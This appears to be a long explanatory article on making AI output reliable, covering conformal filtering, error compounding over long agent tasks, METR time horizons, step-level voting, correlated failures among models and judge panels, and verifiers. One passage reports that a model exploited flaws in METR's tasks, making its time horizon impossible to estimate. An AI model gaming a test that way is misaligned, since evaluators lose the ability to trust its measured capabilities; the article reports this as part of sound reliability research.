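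The guarantee also averages over requests. Suppose carrier A calibrates a filter to 90%, and the filter leaves no false claims in 96% of answers about double charges but only 66% of answers about everything else. Double charges make up 80% of carrier A's disputes, so the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but a customer with a roaming dispute gets much less protection than that. If carrier B, where double charges are only 30% of disputes, used the same filter, its average would be 75%. The guarantee applies only while new requests resemble the calibration set, and the method doesn't detect when they stop. A new version of the model can break the guarantee in the same way.

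Researchers have recently tried to make the protection more even. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) develops a version of the standard method that takes the prompt into account instead of using one threshold for all prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts the method to the prompt. More simply, a carrier could calibrate each kind of dispute separately, but it would need enough checked answers for every kind, including the rare ones.

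Filtering can also break a chain of reasoning. If an answer says that a customer paid twice and is therefore owed $40, a filter might remove the first claim and keep the second, leaving a conclusion with no support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy called coherent factuality, which maps how claims depend on one another and keeps a claim only if the steps behind it are kept too. The guarantee assumes that the map is correct, but a correct map may not be available in practice.

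Some versions of conformal prediction sample several answers and return a set that should include a correct one. They can't make up for missing knowledge. If the model never produces the right answer to 15% of questions, however many times it is sampled, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage. Researchers sometimes get around this by accepting answers that are close enough in meaning to the right one, but the *Geometry-Calibrated* paper warns that this can let through incomplete or misleading answers. Similarly, when a second model labels which claims in the calibration set are true, the guarantee applies only to truth as labeled by that model.

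## How errors accumulate over long tasks and how step-by-step correction works

Thresholds and filters work on one answer at a time, but an agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no mistake can be undone, the chance of getting through n steps is

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance falls to 37% after only 100 steps. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, the agent could fail on only about one step in 100,000. An error rate that looks excellent on a benchmark of short questions can therefore be far too high for a long task.

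The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent and that any error causes the task to fail. Real tasks often break these assumptions, usually in ways that make the agent more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

### Why long tasks can go better than the formula predicts

Many errors are recoverable. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and fix the bug. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, a 99.9% success rate per step becomes 99.99%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

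Errors also come in clusters. An agent that averages one error per 1,000 steps, but makes its errors in bursts of ten, has a burst only once every 10,000 steps on average, so it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 90% of the time.

The steps also differ in risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this case against a version of the argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which concerns tokens, the word pieces that a model writes one by one. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right only 37% of the time and a long report is hopeless. But grammar and the preceding text largely determine most tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They propose two error rates:

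P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and n is the total number of tokens. Suppose a 10,000-token report has 20 key tokens, with an error rate of 1% on those and one in a million on the rest. It would be right 81% of the time. Doubling its length without adding key tokens would lower this only to 80%.

The result depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. If k levels off, reliability hardly depends on length. If k is always 9% of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly, and the same 10,000-token report would have 900 key tokens and almost no chance of being right. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than the text, but the 9% figure doesn't show this. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together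 on one benchmark, so their curves illustrate an argument and aren't fitted to data. Their model suggests that testers should look for the few decisions that matter instead of averaging over every token.

### Task length and the half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most data on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, not how long the agent takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete four times out of five.

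In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's results, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h)

This is the multiplication argument applied to minutes instead of steps, and h is like a radioactive half-life. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth as long.

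Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below shows what a constant hazard rate would give.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
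| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

Every language model has a shorter 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) than Ord's half-life model predicts. The 50% horizons are four to ten times as long as the 80% horizons, whereas the constant failure rate that Ord assumes would make them about three times as long. Agents therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks than the half-life model implies.

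This comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

The ratio between the horizons depends only on the slope β. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, since the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a version with one slope for all models generally predicted held-out results better than a version with a separate slope for each. The difference between Opus 4.6's tenfold ratio and Gemini's fourfold one may therefore be mostly noise.

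Nguyen and Fithian's own fit to 228 tasks and 26 models is better evidence against a constant hazard. Their fit lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length, and difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on 21% of 30-minute tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task carried the same risk of failure per minute, all six runs would have the same result on at most about 7% of these tasks, rather than two-thirds. Much of the failure at a given task length therefore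 comes from tasks that the agent cannot do at all. Trying again or taking a vote across runs helps correct errors only on tasks where results vary.

### What the newest figures can and cannot support

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November on the length of tasks that models can finish. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

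METR's time horizons are much less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Cheating adds more uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR could not produce a robust 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

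Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

For critical work, even 80% reliability is too low. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For the early Mythos Preview, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives three or four minutes. Both numbers are extrapolations, but they suggest that an agent with a 17-hour horizon might manage 99% reliability only on tasks of a few minutes. Longer tasks at that reliability would require correcting errors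 along the way.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests error correction at every step using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 moves for six disks and 1,048,575 for 20. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

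The system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. Give an LLM the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Ask for only the next move and the position that results.
2. Discard the response if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Count each remaining response as a vote, and keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. Pass the winning position to a new LLM call, which makes the next move.

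Each call sees only what it needs for its own step, so the text of a million earlier moves can't confuse it. If a single response is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula follows from a symmetry. Switching every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins.

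At p = 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote, and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99.

| Required lead k | Chance that the wrong answer wins a step | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 increases the cost by a third and lifts the success rate from 36% to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

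Voting is far less efficient on larger pieces of work. Two long answers rarely match exactly, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without an error only once in about 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that working in pieces of 1,000 steps would cost roughly 20,000 times as much as working one step at a time.

### The million-step run

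Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of single steps. Small models that don't write out their reasoning had error rates similar to those of more advanced models, and error rates remained about constant as the number of disks grew. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they projected would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been even cheaper, but its hosting service was less dependable.

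With k set to 3, the system needed at least 3.1 million calls, and it solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. The first three votes on each step accounted for nearly all the cost. After that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

That stubborn step shows that the errors were not entirely independent. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the system accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, because the model had often got stuck in a loop of confused reasoning. Discarding long or malformed responses removed some of the repeated errors, which helped more than the small improvement in the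 average error rate.

One perfect run is limited evidence that the next will also be perfect. After a million steps without an error, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about one in 350,000 per step. At that upper limit, another full run would succeed only 5% of the time. The voting formula gives a much more optimistic forecast, but only if no step is much harder than the ones the researchers sampled.

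### What the method needs

MAKER requires someone to divide the task into small steps first. Meyerson and colleagues gave every call the complete strategy for the puzzle, so they tested whether LLMs can follow a plan, not make one. The answers must also be in a form that a program can compare. A program can easily check whether two votes name the same move, such as "disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 2", but two correct paragraphs of advice will almost never match word for word.

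The last condition is that no wrong answer is likelier than the right one. If the model prefers a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and gives the right one 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of votes at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10. More voting makes such a step worse, and a single one among a million is enough to ruin the result. (Using different models as voters helps only if they don't share the same mistakes.)

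Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether LLM systems can carry out very long sequences of steps, each with a known right answer. They agree that a program of a few lines can solve the puzzle without errors and with almost no computation.

That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the objection still limits what follows from it. The puzzle is easy to program because it has a complete strategy, a position that fits on one line and exactly one right move at each step. These features also make the voting work. When people can describe a task that precisely, they can often write a program for it instead. The method would be most useful for long procedures whose steps require reading ordinary language, such as deciding which charge on a bill a customer's message refers to.

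METR's long tasks are mostly of a different kind. A typical one is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can write out the steps beforehand, and a fresh model call without the history would lack the context it needs. Meyerson and colleagues have built a more general version in which agents also vote on how to split a task. They describe its first results as promising, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, which a calculator does perfectly. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be broken down this way.

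### When correction stops short of zero

Step-level voting can make a short task much more reliable too. If the billing assistant needs ten steps to settle a dispute and gets each one right 99% of the time, it settles about 90% of disputes correctly. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes at each step raises this to 99.9%, provided that all the errors are one-off slips. If half of the errors recur nearly every time the model meets the same case, voting cannot raise the success rate above about 95%, which leaves an error floor of about 5%.

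*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses error floors in systems where agents check each other's work. It draws on the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a phone recover data lost in transmission. The paper's model divides a task into many small claims, such as whether a step in a proof is valid. One agent judges each claim but sometimes abstains. Other agents check groups of claims, and the results can settle claims left open.

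A technique called density evolution predicts the share of claims still open after each round. In the simplest case every claim belongs to three checks and every check covers six claims. Each check reports only whether the number of valid claims in its group is odd or even, so it can settle a claim once the other five are known. If agents abstain on a share ε of claims, then

next p = ε · (1 − (1 − p)^5)²

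Here p is the chance that a claim is still unresolved when one of its checks uses it, and it starts at ε. The expression in brackets is the chance that another check cannot resolve the claim. It is squared because the claim has two other checks.

The result changes sharply at about 43% abstentions. At 40%, repeated rounds settle practically every claim, but at 45% the process stops making progress with about 32% of claims still open.

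Settling every claim also requires that checks never fail and messages always arrive. If agents abstain on 20% of claims and each check has a 5% chance of timing out, at least one claim in 40,000 stays open because its own agent abstained and all three of its checks timed out. Nearer the threshold, small faults leave many more claims open. At 40% abstentions, a 10% chance that a check fails leaves 15% of claims open, and a 10% chance that a message gets lost leaves 33% open. In this example, making sure that agents can read each other's output would help more than making the checks more dependable.

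Real checks are usually less informative than a test of whether a count is odd or even. A software test or a proof checker shows whether every step in a group is right. A pass settles the whole group, but a failure identifies the faulty step only if all the others are already known to be valid. Two unresolved steps in a failed group can therefore stay unresolved forever. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculated an example with 20% abstentions, 70% valid claims and a few failed checks and lost messages. In it, 9.5% of valid claims and 12.9% of faulty ones stayed unresolved, even with more rounds. Groups that overlap in tight loops also raise the minimum unresolved share, in one simulation to 4.7 times the predicted level.

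The analysis covers only failures that leave a claim open, which amounts to abstaining. It assumes that any verdict an agent or a check gives is correct, and that failures are independent. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik therefore limit it to systems where confidently wrong verdicts are negligible compared with the target failure rate. This condition is plausible for a program that checks formal proofs, and they cite Hilbert, a team of LLM agents that is built around such a checker and solved 99.2% of a set of formal mathematics problems. An LLM that judges other LLMs' work doesn't meet the condition if it passes faulty work. Later steps then build on the mistake, and no further round of checking reopens it.

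## Whether redundant models fail together

Voting cannot remove a mistake that one model makes every time, but a different model might not make it. Engineers have long used backups to protect hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that failures from physical wear are independent, so spare parts can make a system much more reliable. But an exact copy of a program has the same design faults as the original. In 1978 researchers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

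Suppose three programs each fail on a request with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If three programs fail independently, each 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time, a 34-fold improvement. If each program fails one time in 10,000, the improvement is more than 3,000-fold. Ordinary programs could then form a system reliable enough for critical work, but only if they really do fail independently.

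### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that no shared test could filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

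Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they often failed together, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments repeated the result, though the amount of overlap varied.

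### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing a program several times used to cost several times as much, which largely confined the technique to safety-critical systems. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 combinations of model and agent software and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

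Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the expected 115 comes from the worst program, which failed so often that it would overlap with others by chance. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 shared failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

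Ron and colleagues then calculated how every possible trio of programs would have done by majority vote. The average failure rate fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 per million for a trio. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for a trio would have been 3p², where p is the rate for a single program, or 0.45 per million. Voting therefore made the programs three times as reliable, rather than the roughly 860 times expected under independence.

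The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of trios contain at least two of those 18, so they fail on all 419, while almost none of the other trios ever fail. Much of the threefold gain comes from outvoting the worst program, which accounts for 56% of all failures. Without that program, the average program would have failed 173 times per million inputs, and voting would have cut that by less than a third.

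Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that redundancy is worth using. They found no failures in 68% of the trios, compared with 56% of single programs, and no trio failed more than 419 times. A majority vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because 27 of them never failed. These results make a fair case for a technique that now costs little. But nobody could have known beforehand that the flawless programs would be in the majority, and the experiment covers only one small program. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a buyer who happened to choose Codex would not have needed a vote.

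The agents' programs failed less often than the students' had. Shape of Code warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment did.

### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

The most common fault in the agents' programs was a geometry error. One launch condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this error, in all three languages.

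Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit. The two are mathematically equivalent, but once the program allows for rounding, they can give different results when the angle is very close to the limit. Using separate teams can't protect against this kind of fault if they all work from the same specification.

Failures can also coincide just because some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.5%. On a hard input, the chance that at least two out of three programs fail is also 50%, so the vote fails on 0.5% of inputs too, compared with the 0.0075% given by the 3p² formula. Voting doesn't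 improve reliability here, even though the programmers never communicated and their programs have no particular mistake in common.

Developers train LLMs on much of the same text, which is another plausible reason the models might fail together. The experiments so far don't separate the effect of shared training text from that of difficult inputs.

### How much of the possible gain voting captures

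In July 2026 a much larger study tested whether varying the model, the language or the prompt makes failures more independent. Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. They then calculated

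share of gain captured = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of its members)

Across all combinations, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. With five programs, average reliability on the study's scale rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

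| What the voters share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69% of the possible gain with five programs. Still, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 with GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest partner available.

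The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the positions of the values. A tester who compared only which tests each program failed would have overestimated how different the programs were. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where a backup would be most useful.

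### Votes on questions of law and medicine

Results for ordinary questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is far more agreement than random errors would produce, even with only three wrong options per question.

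A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have reached about 98%. The actual vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, though a test of 305 questions was enough to identify it here.

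Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They conclude that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer, but that voting cannot recover it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

In medicine, shared errors can be dangerous. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, for which a radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm. On average, the models chose one of these high-risk options 12% of the time. The 15 worst questions accounted for nearly half of these errors, and on each of them between 53% and 97% of the models chose a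 high-risk option. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

Earlier tests had found that a single model's failures can cluster on particular inputs. Here the clusters extend across models, so switching to another model would often not have helped. Wind and colleagues also tried four fixed trios. On average, voting did not beat a trio's best member, and all three models chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. In those cases, a doctor who took a unanimous answer as confirmation would be misled. If three models erred independently, each at the 34-model average rate of 26.5%, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would agree on the same wrong answer even less often.

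### A ceiling on any combination of models

Besides voting, developers can combine models with a router or a cascade. A router sends each request to the model that seems most likely to handle it well. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a better one when the first model's confidence seems low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that all these methods have the same upper limit. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of requests, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time.

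On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics questions, all 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best model got 83.6% right, and a perfect router, which picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one, would have got 94.8%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate of shared failure, β, could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Developers usually judge whether models will complement each other by measuring how strongly their errors correlate in pairs. Pairwise figures cannot reveal β. Suppose a company has four equally common kinds of request and is considering two trios of models:

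| Trio | First model fails on | Second model fails on | Third model fails on | All three fail | Majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Kinds 1 and 2 | Kinds 1 and 3 | Kinds 1 and 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Y | Kinds 1 and 2 | Kinds 1 and 3 | Kinds 2 and 3 | 0% | 75% |

In both trios, each model fails on half of the requests and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. A perfect router would be right 75% of the time with trio X and all of the time with trio Y, but a vote would do much better with X. The company would have to run all three models on the same requests and count how often all three fail. On MATH-500, an estimate based on pairwise correlations put β at about 2%, less than half the true figure.

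A router may not be able to reach a high ceiling. Chen tried four routers on an easier mix of questions with 15 models, and none clearly beat always using the single best model. One router, an LLM given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures because some model may guess correctly, and customers rarely supply options with their questions. Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions on which at least one model had always been right in multiple-choice form, and asked them again without the options. All the models then failed on ten of them.

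### Panels of judges

The same problem affects the oracle. Many testers replace a single LLM judge with a panel, expecting the judges to correct one another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

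If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

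Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth about two votes on a different test, in which judges chose the better of two responses. Shared difficulty doesn't explain most of the shortfall either. When Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, at least two-thirds of it remained on every dataset. The models seem to share errors that people don't make. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same datasets.

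Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

### What reduces shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

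P(both accept the same false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. It almost disappears when errors are rare, leaving a joint failure rate close to ρp for two equally accurate models. Suppose two billing assistants each fail 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. They fail together about 0.31% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Making both assistants more accurate reduces their shared failures in proportion, but if ρ stays the same, the second still fails on about 30% of the cases where the first fails.

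Using models from different developers is the usual way to lower ρ, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treats a claim as true. Across 15 open models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the rate at which both models treated false claims as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Among Kohli's judges, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies.

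A company gets more from mixing models if they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three samples from the best one, and the mixed votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When the models differed in quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the best, and on the harder of two test sets the votes were on average ten points less accurate than their best member. It is unclear whether stronger models fail more alike. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures were more correlated among more capable models, while Pato Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

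Removing the cause of a shared error can help more than adding voters. In the radiology study, short notes in which clinicians supported the correct answer cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the notes, so this reduction is an upper limit. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology website reduced the rate only to 9.6%. Disagreement between versions can also reveal an ambiguous passage in a specification, and rewriting that passage could fix the fault in every version.

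Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

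Testing cannot establish that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical systems require. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

Redundancy can also be used just to detect possible errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, because the crew could still land safely without it. A company could likewise hand a case to staff whenever its models disagree. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 91% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and 63% of the rest, so disagreement helped identify errors. But the judges disagreed on 68% of the items. At these rates, a company following this rule would hand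 over most of its cases, and about one in eleven of the answers it kept would still be wrong.

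## Checking outputs against a specification

Combining models fails when they all make the same mistake. A check that never accepts a wrong answer blocks that mistake however many models make it. An LLM that is often wrong can therefore produce reliable output if each attempt must pass a good enough check before it reaches the user.

Such a check needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy, and a verifier, which is a separate program, model or person that checks the output before anyone uses it. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of its outputs, and the verifier accepts a share a of the wrong outputs and rejects a share r of the right ones. Then

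error rate among accepted outputs = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − r))

The numerator counts the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the denominator counts all the outputs it accepts. The table assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

| Share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts | Final error rate if the model is wrong 20% of the time | Final error rate if the model is wrong 2% of the time |
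|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A tenfold better verifier therefore helps about as much as a tenfold better model. The top row corresponds to the LLM judges described earlier, which caught about one defect in five. Wrongly rejecting good outputs mostly wastes time, because the system has to try again or pass the case to a person.

A verifier can bring a model that is wrong 20% of the time down to one error in 100,000 only if it accepts at most four of every 100,000 wrong outputs. To confirm that rate by the 3/n rule, a tester would have to show the verifier 75,000 wrong outputs and see it reject every one. Very low error rates are therefore practical mainly with verifiers whose soundness follows from how they work.

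Retrying can make a wrong answer more likely to reach the user if the verifier is unsound. On a hard request, a model might be right only 1% of the time, while the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. With a single attempt, the user gets a wrong answer about 5% of the time and usually gets no answer. If the system retries until the verifier accepts something, the user gets a wrong answer 83% of the time.

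### The Blocksworld experiment and its successors

An experiment with GPT-4, now of historical interest, shows how much the verifier matters. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used 100 problems from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program called VAL can check any plan by applying the rules to each move.

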